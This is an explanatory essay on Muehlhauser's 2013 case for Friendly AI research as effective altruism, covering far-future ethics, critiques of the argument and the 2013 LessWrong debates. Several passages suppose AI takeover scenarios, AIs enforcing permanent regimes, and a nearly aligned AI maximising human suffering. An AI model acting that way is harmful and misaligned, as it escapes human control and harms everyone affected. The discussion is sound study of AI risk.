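# Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 case for Friendly AI research as effective altruism

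## What the June 2013 post argued

*Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* is a short essay that Luke Muehlhauser published in June 2013 on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was executive director. He sketched an argument that research on Friendly AI might be one of the most efficient ways to do good. Friendly AI was then the name for a smarter-than-human AI whose goals are stable and good for humanity. People in the field now mostly call this research AI alignment.

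### MIRI and effective altruism in 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By MIRI's account, the founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky came to see the problem with that over the next three years. Muehlhauser's opening line slightly simplifies this history by placing Friendly AI at the founding. The institute took its new name in January 2013. Singularity University had just bought its annual conference, and MIRI (2013) explained that the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion.

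Effective altruism is the project, and the community around it, of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. In July 2013, in *Four Focus Areas of Effective Altruism*, Muehlhauser listed the movement's areas in rough order of size: poverty reduction, "meta" work such as career advice, the far future (which included MIRI), and animal suffering.

The institute also had a serious critic inside the movement, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, which donors kept asking to look at the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built an AI it had every reason to think Friendly, because nobody could test the theory before the world's fate depended on it. He thought the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which works out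 options and displays them, as Google Maps does, without acting on them. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter. His doubts about the organisation included its limited endorsements and a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Still, he considered reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising cause. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

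In April 2013, MIRI announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would do less public outreach and shift its research towards Friendly AI mathematics. One problem it had in mind was the "Löbian obstacle". An AI that rewrites itself needs grounds to trust its successor's reasoning, but by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a consistent formal system of ordinary strength cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

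### From the far future to machine superintelligence

Muehlhauser began the post with what had changed since 2000. Effective altruism had more publicity and better research behind it. Nick Beckstead, who was finishing a philosophy doctorate at Rutgers, had spelled out the assumptions behind the claim that the far future matters most. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was writing a book that organised years of scattered work on machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky had begun to list the open problems he counted as Friendly AI research. Muehlhauser valued the shared vocabulary almost as much as the arguments. He wrote that he and his colleagues had often spent the first hour of a conversation working out what the other person meant.

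Muehlhauser offered his argument as a sketch for others to discuss, because estimating cost-effectiveness is hard even for malaria nets and harder for attempts to shape the far future. In the next month's newsletter, he called it a "bare-bones version" of an argument for MIRI and others to elaborate and criticise (Muehlhauser, 2013).

The post builds on an argument from Beckstead (2013), *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Humanity, or whatever valuable successors it has, may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. Some things people can do now would shift the path of that future by an amount that is not ridiculously small, and Beckstead counted one part in a million as enough. So, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for that path.

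He explained what he meant by a path with the example of curing a child's blindness. The proximate benefit is that the child has a better life. The child's country may also grow very slightly faster, which moves the world along the path it was already on. A trajectory change, by contrast, lastingly alters how well the long-run future goes. The extreme case is preventing an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future value). A 1% risk of losing everything reduces the expected value of the future by 1%, which is still an astronomical amount.

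Muehlhauser argued that, under certain moral assumptions, reducing existential risk matters far more than global health or poverty work. One such assumption is risk neutrality, which values a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives as much as saving one life for certain. He also ranked reducing existential risk above speeding up development, which might increase that risk.

He then qualified the ranking in two ways, both of which cause problems later. First, averting extinction would be worth more than a small improvement in values or institutions, but the small improvement might be much easier to achieve. Second, ordinary good works might have large "ripple effects". In his deliberately far-fetched example, curing iodine deficiency in India could produce thousands more first-rate thinkers two generations later, who help humanity through a dangerous century.

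Beckstead's claims were more modest than the slogan suggests. He wrote that the thesis could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence, but that he did not have great confidence in it. By "from a global perspective" he meant priorities for the world in general, and he warned that the best thing for an individual to do could be quite different. Muehlhauser quoted the phrase without that warning.

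Muehlhauser thought machine superintelligence was probably inevitable unless a global catastrophe stopped scientific progress first. Once it existed, he argued, it might be effective enough to override every other trend, and the values people had built into it, on purpose or by accident, would determine how the future went. On this view, nearly all of anyone's influence on the far future comes through their effect on how machine superintelligence is developed.

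Muehlhauser compared the situation to launching an interstellar probe. In the analogy, the expansion of the universe is carrying distant solar systems out of reach, and there is time to send just one probe to colonise them. Events on Earth will affect those systems only if they change what the probe carries.

The probe is a good image for the claim, but many things affect a probe's contents, including the engineering, who pays for it, who is in charge, how rushed they are and how well they were taught. If the iodine programme produces better engineers, it also affects what goes into the probe. So you can fully accept the bottleneck and still not know whether to spend your money on Friendly AI theory or on something several steps removed from it.

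Muehlhauser left room for this. He closed with three "potential defeaters", considerations that would undo the argument if they held up:

- Perhaps one or more of Beckstead's moral assumptions is wrong.
- Perhaps influence on the far future does not run almost entirely through machine superintelligence.
- Perhaps Friendly AI research is not, today, a particularly efficient way to influence how machine superintelligence develops.

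Under the last of these, Muehlhauser named several rivals to Friendly AI research: strategy research on AI risk (the study of how advanced AI may arrive and which interventions would help), better technological forecasting, improving science in general, and improving and spreading effective altruism and rationality. He added that there were many others.

### The five-step version

The clearest statement of the argument is in a footnote. Beckstead had suggested it in private correspondence, without necessarily endorsing it, and in paraphrase it runs:

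1. To a first approximation, humanity's future is all that matters.
2. That future depends on how machine intelligence unfolds much more than on anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence unfold in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way of doing that.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of doing Friendly AI research.

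Muehlhauser referred readers to Beckstead's dissertation for premise 1 and, in large part, to Bostrom's forthcoming book for premise 2. He said that steps 3 and 5 follow informally from what comes before them. Premise 4 seemed to him the most dubious part of the argument and the least explored in the literature.

He was right to single it out, but the problem is bigger than his remark suggests, because step 3 doesn't really follow. Read literally, step 3 covers any project that helps at all, at any price, even a billion-dollar programme that improved humanity's chances by one part in a trillion. In another footnote, Muehlhauser described effective altruism as decision theory applied to philanthropy, which means choosing the available option with the highest expected value. A presumption that ignores costs and alternatives is not much use by that standard.

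If V is the value at stake in how machine intelligence unfolds, and a project costing c dollars secures, in expectation, a fraction f of V, then the project buys fV/c per dollar. If premises 1 and 2 are true, V is gigantic, and almost any positive f looks impressive. But V is the same for every project, so it cancels when you compare two of them, leaving only the difference in f/c. The size of V therefore doesn't help in choosing between Friendly AI research and strategy research. It also helps less than you would expect in a comparison with malaria nets, because nets have ripple effects and therefore an f of their own. Nobody knows how big that f is. Beckstead said the same about ordinary good works in general, and called it a major gap in knowledge.

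The sign of f also matters. Step 3 is about projects that make things go better, and part of the dispute was whether MIRI's work did. Karnofsky expected it to have no effect, but thought that if it did change the risk of extinction, the work would increase that risk by encouraging people to build agents instead of tools.

The steps also fit together oddly. If step 3 were true as written, premise 4 would be far stronger than the argument needs, because it would be enough for Friendly AI research to help somewhat. Premise 4 includes the word "most" because helping somewhat is obviously not enough. Once step 3 is weakened to something believable, such as a presumption for whichever project does the most good for its cost, the argument depends on premise 4 for the entire comparison between projects.

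"Most promising" could describe either the average return on all spending on Friendly AI research or the return on the next dollar. Suppose the first million dollars of Friendly AI research buys ten units of risk reduction and the second million buys one, while a first million spent on strategy research would buy four. Friendly AI research then has the higher average, at five and a half units per million, but the second million would do more good in strategy research. These numbers are invented, and in a field as small as this one was in 2013, later funding could easily have bought more than earlier funding. The five steps don't establish whether returns were falling or rising.

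MIRI had made a choice of this kind two months earlier, when it prioritised mathematics over strategy research without ranking it as more important. It said that more high-quality strategy research would have high value, but that very few people could do it, which made it difficult to buy. Small mathematics workshops cost about $5,000 each. MIRI also had a comparative advantage in technical work, because Yudkowsky had done more of it than anyone. And a mathematician can take up a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's worries about AI. Muehlhauser (2013) told supporters that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on a draft of the institute's first mathematical result within hours. These are sensible reasons for one organisation with a particular staff to do mathematics, but they concern how MIRI should spend its next dollar and fall well short of showing that Friendly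 AI research was the best route for everyone.

The wider comparison didn't exist yet. In the July interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked how anyone could make progress on such empirical questions. Beckstead recommended surveys of how important and how tractable different causes are, and studies of how civilisation had coped with unprecedented challenges. He thought the work MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were doing on specific future challenges could help too.

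### Humanity's project or MIRI's

Even if premise 4 is true, it follows only that Friendly AI research is worth doing, not who should do it. A donor deciding about MIRI also has to believe that MIRI is good at the work, that it would spend the next dollar on it, and that nobody else would have done the same thing without the gift. Karnofsky had already argued in 2012 that caring about a cause is not a good reason to fund an organisation merely because it is the only one working on it. In the July 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser mentioned the essay in a letter that went on to ask for donations, with backers matching gifts up to $200,000, so readers could easily have mistaken the essay for a case for giving to MIRI.

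In the first footnote of his post, Muehlhauser explained that he was writing about the value of humanity in general creating Friendly AI, whereas Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or some equivalent group, creating it. Muehlhauser was less confident that MIRI should try. When he and Yudkowsky revised the institute's bylaws in early 2013, they settled on a compromise. The mission statement lists research, raising awareness and advising others, and its last item has MIRI building such an AI itself "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped that this would never be necessary. He also noted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of building the first Friendly AI, but he stayed open to the possibility that trying would turn out to be the wisest course.

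The same footnote comes closest in the post to a positive case for premise 4. Muehlhauser worried that the world's elites would not find the problem fashionable until AI was only a few decades away, when developing the mathematics in time would be especially difficult. Humanity would then have to gamble its survival on powerful systems it had little reason to trust. If the mathematics takes decades and the people with money and prestige will start late, early work is worth a lot even when it is slow and uncertain, and a small institute might be the only place doing it. This argument depends on guesses that people could reach a mathematical theory of Friendly AI by starting early and that others would not take up the problem soon.

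## Does the far future matter most, and does it depend on AI?

Premise 1 of Muehlhauser's argument, that humanity's future is nearly all that matters, comes from Beckstead's dissertation. Beckstead's case for it starts with a guess about how long civilisation could last. He gave humanity or its successors at least a 1% chance of surviving another billion years, about as long as the Earth stays habitable. If they did, he gave them at least a 1% chance of settling other star systems and lasting 100 trillion years. Together these figures give an expected future of 10 billion years. He admitted that any exact number would be arbitrary, but thought that going below 1% meant claiming to know too much about the distant future.

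To turn years into value, he divided history into periods of, say, a century each, and made four assumptions about how to score them:

- **Period Independence:** by and large, how much a good century adds to history doesn't depend on what happens in other centuries.
- **Additionality:** a century of people living good lives is better than a century with nobody in it.
- **Temporal Impartiality:** the date makes no difference. If someone buries broken glass in a forest, it is just as bad for a child to step on it in 110 years as in 10.
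- **Risk Neutrality:** an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Beckstead defended Period Independence by imagining that world leaders decide to build an asteroid defence, then learn that a huge and happy civilisation once lived in an unreachable part of the universe. If extra lives counted for less the more lives there had already been, this news would make the defence less worth building, which would be odd.

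If future centuries go about as well as the last one, these assumptions make the expected future worth 100 million times the last century. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. Making the present century twice as good for the whole world would add one century of proximate benefits, and faster development might bring progress forward by a few decades. Beckstead noted that both comparisons leave out ripple effects.

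### Surviving or doing better

The same arithmetic applies to trajectory changes other than preventing extinction. Beckstead's examples include changes to values, social norms and political systems. The particular group of men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written it differently, and it is now hard to change.

Suppose one project cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, which gains 0.1% of the future's value. Another project has a 20% chance of making a lasting 1% improvement to the future, so its expected gain is 0.2%. The second project's gain depends on humanity surviving, but it is still larger than the first's as long as survival is more likely than not.

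These numbers are invented, and a project with "a 20% chance of a lasting 1% improvement" is much harder to find than to describe. Beckstead thought that people usually can't predict small trajectory changes, and that the best way to produce them might be indirect, such as better education. Still, he saw no clear reason to put existential risk first, and he rejected Bostrom's "maxipok" rule that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

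The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) developed the same idea with larger numbers in *Better Futures*. In his example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future it can expect if it survives is only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%). Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72% (80% of 90%), which is 36 times as much. MacAskill claimed only that the two problems are roughly comparable in priority, not that the second deserves 36 times the effort, because it may be much harder to make progress on.

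He and Guive Assadi later argued against maxipok directly in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). A commenter on the forum version, *Against Maxipok*, replied that most of the lasting changes they worry about would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. That is a reasonable point about definitions, but it doesn't help a donor choose between projects.

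### Objections to premise 1

People who hold a strict person-affecting view deny Additionality. They think creating a happy person isn't good in itself, because nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed. On this view, extinction is bad mainly for the people it kills. Beckstead thought this view has obviously implausible implications about extinction. Moderate versions count each extra person as some fraction of an existing person, so if that fraction is reasonable, an astronomical number of extra people still has astronomical value.

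Other people believe that there is no moral reason to create happy lives but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. In *What does the future ask of us?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that, given a further assumption, the far future can matter overwhelmingly on this view too. But the priority would be to prevent a lasting future full of suffering, and an empty universe would be no great loss. Someone who believes this could care a lot about the values of a superintelligence and very little about whether humanity spreads into space.

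Risk Neutrality leads to problems with long shots. As Beckstead acknowledged, the simplest theories that support his thesis also imply "fanaticism", on which any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He found that rejecting fanaticism means giving up other principles that seem obvious. He had no solution, and advised people to keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully", which doesn't tell them which long shots to take.

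Karnofsky's refusal was more practical. In emails from early 2014, he, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed why GiveWell recommended malaria nets if future people count. Karnofsky said that he valued future people as much as present ones, but had no idea how likely humanity was to colonise space and wouldn't base his giving on something he knew so little about. He compared the typical donor to a dentist who knows nothing about Africa and wants to spend a week helping it, and said he would probably tell the dentist to spend the week on dentistry.

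Yudkowsky also rejected the argument that "if there's even a chance" people must act, but he warned against the opposite mistake of giving up too easily. In 2009 he trusted economists so little that he expected the US stimulus plan to achieve nothing. By 2014 he believed that if policymakers had shared his despair and given up, they would have caused another Great Depression.

Karnofsky was probably right about a donor with two hours a year to spare. But his point doesn't refute Beckstead's thesis, because that is about the world's priorities. The worry about long shots is also weaker when the danger is fairly likely, even if one donor, like one voter, may have only a tiny chance of making the difference.

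### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad left the ethics alone and attacked the arithmetic. In *High risk, low reward*, he argued that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason, in most models, to call reducing it astronomically valuable. His simplest model gives every century the same value v and the same extinction risk r, and counts a century only if humanity gets through it. The expected value of the future is then

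v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point, with later risks unchanged, adds 0.01 to the chance of surviving it. Survival is worth five centuries (this one plus the expected four after it), so the gain is 0.05 of a century. If the risk were 2% per century, the same cut would gain half a century. Even removing this century's risk altogether would gain only one century, whatever r is.

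Beckstead's one-in-a-million cut in risk was worth 100 centuries. In Thorstad's model, at 20% risk per century, the same cut is worth a little over four hours. The results differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about risk in later centuries. At a constant 20%, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is practically zero, so Beckstead's 1% figure for that chance assumes that the risk will fall a long way.

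Many people who think current risk is high believe that humanity is in a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains about eight centuries, 160 times the 0.05 centuries gained if risk stays at 20%. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the gain is about 1.4 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, the gain is back to 0.05.

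Thorstad examined three reasons to expect a short dangerous period and found all three too weak. Humanity may grow wiser, but nobody has explained how it would become wise enough quickly enough. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology drives most of the risk, and safety technology can be dangerous too. Settling space would protect people from asteroids, which are a very small part of the risk, but would do much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI.

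These are good criticisms, but the time of perils can matter even to someone who isn't confident in it. Someone who gives the two-century version a 10% chance, and constant risk the other 90%, should still value the one-point cut at about 0.85 centuries, 17 times the original figure. Thorstad has accepted this reasoning. He has said that a credence of one in 100,000 in the time of perils would weaken the case for working on the far future by five orders of magnitude, and that other considerations might eliminate what remained.

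In a footnote, Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI will itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single power that can manage the risks. Muehlhauser expected something close to this. Premise 1 is therefore more secure if premise 2 is true, and Thorstad's objection applies most strongly to people who fear AI but don't expect it to end the dangerous period.

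### How AI could make values permanent

So far, nobody has been able to control the distant future. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and later judges reinterpret their constitutions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill described how AI could remove these limits.

Suppose a government wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AI to enforce the constitution and gives it control of the police and the army. It stores copies of the AI in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all. If the government worries that later systems have drifted, it reloads the original AI to check them. MacAskill compared this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. Rulers might also live indefinitely as digital minds. They might choose the preferences of the beings they create, and they wouldn't need much surveillance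 of citizens designed to like the regime.

This case for premise 2 is much more detailed than the one in Muehlhauser's post. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson had criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, objecting that a power with stable values would have to take over and impose its will everywhere, forever. He thought only a sudden leap in one AI's abilities could even remotely produce such a power, and he doubted it would happen. MacAskill's 2025 essay weakens this objection, since individual countries could fix their own values and two rivals could sign a treaty that AI systems enforce. But the objection still has some force, because a country that fixes its values has to keep its share of power indefinitely, and nobody knows how likely that is.

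### Does everything pass through AI?

Muehlhauser claimed that influence on the far future passes "almost entirely" through machine superintelligence. MacAskill's estimate was more moderate: he expected events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be. He expected most of that third to come from things other than extinction or an AI takeover, such as a small group seizing power. AI makes many of these possible, so he partly agrees with premise 2. But a theory of Friendly AI wouldn't determine who gets to use the AI or what they want.

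He also questioned the usual view that an AI takeover would be the end of everything. Even if AI killed every human, it would probably go on to build its own civilisation. Calling this a long-run disaster means judging that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. Friendly AI research was therefore always partly about how good the future will be, and someone who dismisses all such judgements as hopeless loses much of the long-run case for it.

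Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) recorded a conversation about where they disagreed. Karnofsky described humanity's path to the stars as a series of steps, and said human-level AI was probably one of them. But he thought that people who simply did good had a better record of improving the long run than people who tried to predict where humanity was heading. He added that wealthier societies get better at noticing and handling strange problems, and that MIRI probably owed its existence to economic growth. Yudkowsky expected both success and failure to come through "something weird", such as AI, and wasn't sure that society had become any better at handling emergencies since the 1940s. But he agreed that, other things equal, greater wealth helps.

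The probe analogy allows only one launch, so slow or widely shared development of AI would be a bigger problem for it. If many companies and states build AI over decades, no single team writes its values, and laws, markets and treaties keep shaping the result. You can still say that influence passes through "the development of machine superintelligence", but the phrase then covers most of politics and economics. That broad claim is more likely to be true but less useful for choosing a project.

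A catastrophe before AI, which Muehlhauser allowed for in the MIRI post, is a clear exception. Someone who prevents a civilisation-ending pandemic before AI arrives has affected the far future without improving any AI. This exception matters more the longer AI takes to arrive. If the yearly risk of such a catastrophe is 0.2% (another invented number), the total risk is about 10% over fifty years but only 2% over ten.

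AI progress since 2013 therefore supports premise 2, because it makes it much easier to believe that AI will transform the world and leaves less time for something else to happen first. MacAskill has changed his own work in response, telling 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he now studies how to prepare for human-level AI that might arrive within a few years. He was looking for neglected problems about as important as AI takeover, which he would have no reason to do if alignment were the only thing that mattered. However, more capable systems are weak evidence that anyone's values will become permanent. Several competing companies are building them, which looks more like the shared development that Muehlhauser's analogy leaves out than like the launch of a single probe.

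## Could Friendly AI research succeed? The 2013 dispute on LessWrong

Muehlhauser's post did little to defend premise 4, but people argued about it that year on LessWrong, a forum about rationality where many of MIRI's staff and supporters wrote. They weren't replying to him. No LessWrong thread in the week after the post was devoted to it, and the main discussion of MIRI's chances cites two other MIRI documents. But Yudkowsky and MIRI research fellow Carl Shulman, who both took part, had given Muehlhauser feedback on his post.

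### Betting without odds

Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford), an effective altruist living in Oxford, agreed that the far future matters most by far. He also thought people could influence it, but not reliably, so he planned to go back to supporting GiveWell's recommended charities, except when donating elsewhere would teach him something about what works.

Hurford's best evidence was that impressive estimates of cost-effectiveness tend to shrink when checked. One published estimate of the cost of a year of healthy life through deworming was $3.41. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheets, and the corrected figure was $326.43. GiveWell had also estimated that VillageReach, once its top charity, saved lives for under $1,000 each, but later became unsure whether the charity had any effect. Hurford argued that if this happens with medical programmes, nobody should trust far looser calculations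 about AI.

Hurford compared speculative giving to a $2 lottery ticket that might win $100, where the chance of winning is known only to be somewhere around 1 in 150 to 1 in 10. He found this bet unappealing, but it's a good bet with his numbers. The ticket breaks even at a 1 in 50 chance. If every probability in the range is equally likely, the average chance of winning is about 5%, and the ticket is worth about $5.30.

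A lottery should put you off because the seller, as one commenter pointed out, sets the rules to take your money. Nobody designed AI risk for that purpose. But charities do compete for donations, and the ones with the most inflated estimates are likely to attract attention, so the deworming story is a better argument than the lottery.

Other commenters replied that Hurford was measuring the wrong thing. The Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell recommended, has well-studied effects on people alive now, but nobody has studied its effects over the next million years. One commenter thought there was a stronger case for MIRI's effect on the far future than for the malaria charity's. In another thread, Yudkowsky said it would be a miracle if the best charity for saving lives now were also the best for influencing AI. He thought this about as likely as a local kitten shelter being the best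 way to save human lives.

That is a good reply to anyone who treats evidence about malaria as evidence about the far future, but it doesn't make MIRI more likely to succeed. One commenter asked how anybody would know if MIRI were useless. Another listed possible signs, such as outside assessors consistently rejecting its assumptions, or a demonstration that a self-modifying AI can't have stable values. Such evidence could take a long time to arrive. One suggestion was to give MIRI $150 million for basic research and wait 15 to 20 years.

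### A "medium" chance of success

Yudkowsky had argued that MIRI had a medium probability of success. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), Hurford asked where this estimate came from and what counted as success.

Yudkowsky answered that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, though he wouldn't count his life wasted if others used MIRI's work. His main reason for hope was that almost nobody else was working on the problem. It's hard to add much when many people are already working on something, but, he wrote, "this is not a well-tugged rope!" He also suspected that people assumed the mathematics must be hard because it was important, and that they would expect workshops and paid researchers to make progress if nothing depended on it.

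A commenter with the username Furcas accepted the point about progress but doubted that MIRI would succeed. Furcas argued that humanity gets only one attempt at Friendly AI, and that MIRI was racing against researchers with the easier problem of building a powerful AI of any kind. If one of them finished first, Furcas argued, being 80% of the way to Friendly AI would not help.

Another commenter, roystgnr, made the distinction that I find most useful here.

 

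The shortage of other researchers is excellent evidence that MIRI's work won't be redundant, but not that anyone will solve the problem in time. Programmers had only recently produced a C compiler that was proven correct. They still couldn't write even simple high-performance software without exploitable bugs, although far more people were working on that than on Friendly AI.

Neglect matters because the first few researchers in a field can often add more than the thousandth. But a field may be empty because nobody has noticed it, because it is hopeless, or because it is too early to start, and it looks much the same in each case.

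When commenters pressed Yudkowsky for a number, he declined, saying that people sometimes do the impossible and that he didn't know how to estimate the chance of it. As an example, he asked who would have predicted that he would write the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction in the world and use it to recruit mathematics olympiad medallists. He preferred to ask whether there was a better way to attack the hardest part of the problem without relying on somebody else to perform a miracle, an approach he was willing to call "heroic epistemology".

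Shulman replied that people needed an estimate because Yudkowsky was asking for money and time they could use elsewhere. He was also less impressed by Yudkowsky's track record. The fan fiction had succeeded, but several earlier projects had not, including a plan to build AI, with no work on making it Friendly, before a nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky expected by 2015.

Shulman thought ordinary evidence could support great expectations. Before Facebook, he had considered Mark Zuckerberg the most promising entrepreneur he knew, and would have put his expected wealth in the hundreds of millions of dollars. He could also believe that a young scientist might do work worthy of a Nobel Prize. He would need much more evidence to believe that someone would do such work ten times, which nobody has done.

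Shulman and Yudkowsky tried to agree on a test of whether the research was succeeding. Shulman suggested that independent AI experts judge the output of MIRI's workshops, if possible without knowing whose work it was. Yudkowsky thought academics would be terrible judges of anything short of overwhelming evidence. Shulman also said he would stop complaining if a small MIRI team produced two advances as big as Judea Pearl's causal networks, a major tool for reasoning about cause and effect. Yudkowsky replied that MIRI shouldn't release such results to the world, though it might show them to a trusted overseer. Most donors would therefore never have seen some of the best evidence that the research was succeeding.

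Yudkowsky was right that a donor can compare projects without knowing any project's absolute chance of success. But "attack the hardest part" is a poor way to compare them, because it leaves out how much progress another dollar would bring on the hardest part and whether that dollar would do more good on something easier.

### MIRI's share of the credit

Shulman thought that all work on AI risk, over all time, had a small-to-medium chance of making an astronomical difference. In Hurford's thread, he argued that MIRI's share had to be far smaller because MIRI was tiny compared with governments and the rest of AI research. AI might also be too far away for MIRI's work to matter, MIRI's approach might turn out to be irrelevant, or other people might do the same work later.

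To use invented numbers, if the whole cause had a 5% chance of changing the outcome and one group accounted for 1% of that chance, the group's own chance of making the difference would be 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

Hurford similarly argued that even if superintelligence will shape the future and MIRI is one of the only groups working on it, it doesn't follow that MIRI will shape the future. A supporter with the username Rain gave MIRI about a 10% chance. When Hurford asked why, Rain admitted they couldn't break the number down, and Muehlhauser said the correct term was "ass-pull number".

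Shulman had several reasons to expect help from elsewhere. Bill Gates and Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, already roughly understood the risk but thought it was too early to act. Shulman expected people like them to pay attention once AI looked close. Early AI systems could also help, if people restrained and tested them carefully. If 10 to 50 humans could solve the problem in under 50 years, then 100 to 500 AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times faster, should need less than a month, since the speed alone turns 50 years into about 15 days.

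Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer who had supported MIRI, doubted that the AIs would be good at the right things, because he saw Friendliness as mostly a philosophical problem and expected early AIs to be better at technical work, including making AI more powerful. Shulman suggested giving them small tasks that people could check, such as finding a machine-checkable proof of a lemma. He agreed that the biggest challenge was coordination, because the plan needed enough peace and cooperation for people to use the head start for safety work.

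If help is likely to come later, it may be better to prepare for it than to start on the theory now. Shulman asked Yudkowsky whether, if it were 1960, he would rather have ten smart people trying to build Friendly AI for the next 20 years, or a billion dollars, a large movement and several research teams starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both.

The commenter Kawoomba asked why Shulman worked at MIRI if he thought its chances were so low. Shulman said that he was glad MIRI existed and that it had reduced the risk, though by far less than ten percentage points. Most laboratories working on malaria vaccines won't invent one, but they can still be worth funding. The world economy produced about $80 trillion a year, and he valued a 10% chance of preventing an existential catastrophe in the trillions of dollars. Even the invented 0.05% would be worth $40 billion if humanity's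 survival were worth only one year of world output.

That is plenty to justify funding a small institute, but other projects were worth funding too. Shulman had just spent a month with effective altruists in England, and the donors he met were also considering career advice, the Future of Humanity Institute, GiveWell's charities (to help GiveWell grow) and a fund that would invest the money until something better came along. Hurford was choosing among options like these, so showing that MIRI easily qualified as worth funding didn't settle his choice.

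### Could the research do harm?

Dai also worried that the research might make things worse. A small chance of an enormous benefit is a good reason to act only if the possible harm is smaller. Dai believed that researchers would have to get most of the way to building a general AI before they could start on many problems specific to Friendliness. MIRI's work on decision theory and on logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted) might therefore bring AI closer and leave less time for everything else. Gathering dozens of the world's best researchers might also provoke competitors.

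Yudkowsky wasn't convinced. He said that researchers should mostly keep to themselves any results that would speed up AI, and that he saw no plausible way for a planet to survive without somebody doing MIRI's job. Dai answered that no AI researcher is convinced by this worry when it concerns their own work.

Muehlhauser conceded more. He called the theft of results "a big worry" and suggested security like the Manhattan Project's, though Soviet spies infiltrated that project. He also said people could safely start on some Friendliness problems right away. Dai agreed, and had suggested some, such as consciousness and the foundations of ethics, but pointed out that MIRI was concentrating on other things.

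In another thread, about whether a Friendly AI team could be sane and careful enough, Muehlhauser asked whether Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40. Dai wasn't sure, because an AI with almost the right values might be worse than one indifferent to people. An indifferent AI might fill the universe with paperclips, but one concerned with people might maximise their suffering if its values were slightly wrong.

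Suppose an indifferent AI scores 0, a Friendly one scores 1 and a nearly Friendly one scores −10. Research would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of a Friendly AI by two percentage points and the chance of a nearly Friendly one by 0.3 points. These numbers are also invented, and nobody in the thread had real ones.

Muehlhauser said that an earlier discussion had already persuaded him of Dai's point. He wanted to know how much an attempt at Friendly AI would raise the chance of such an outcome, and he expected work on Friendly AI to help answer this more than any other research would. Dai then asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if the answer turned out to be bad, since by then it might have attracted many people who simply enjoyed the technical problems. Muehlhauser accepted the point and passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss it in person.

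Muehlhauser had a partial answer to the worry about speed. He thought a nonprofit had only a slim chance of meaningfully accelerating AI, or of building Friendly AI before anyone else built the ordinary kind. This makes MIRI look less dangerous, but it also makes its research unlikely to save the world in the most direct way. He accepted that, and said MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere.

### What the mathematics was for

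In Hurford's thread, Muehlhauser guessed that the best things to do about AI risk at that point were "movement-building and learning". He then had to explain why MIRI was spending the year on mathematics.

Part of his explanation was that technical problems attracted exceptionally talented researchers, some of whom later turned to strategy, while many of the best people lost interest if they had nothing concrete to work on. His example was Paul Christiano, an olympiad silver medallist who first became interested in using cryptography to confine an AI. Christiano then spent more than 200 hours talking to Shulman and became, in Muehlhauser's view, one of the most useful strategists in the field.

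Muehlhauser also expected to learn from the attempt whether Friendly AI was much harder than ordinary AI, whether many people could work on it in parallel, whether a company like Google could do most of it, and which parts had to stay secret. He compared MIRI to a start-up, which should do some planning and then find out what works by trying to build the product.

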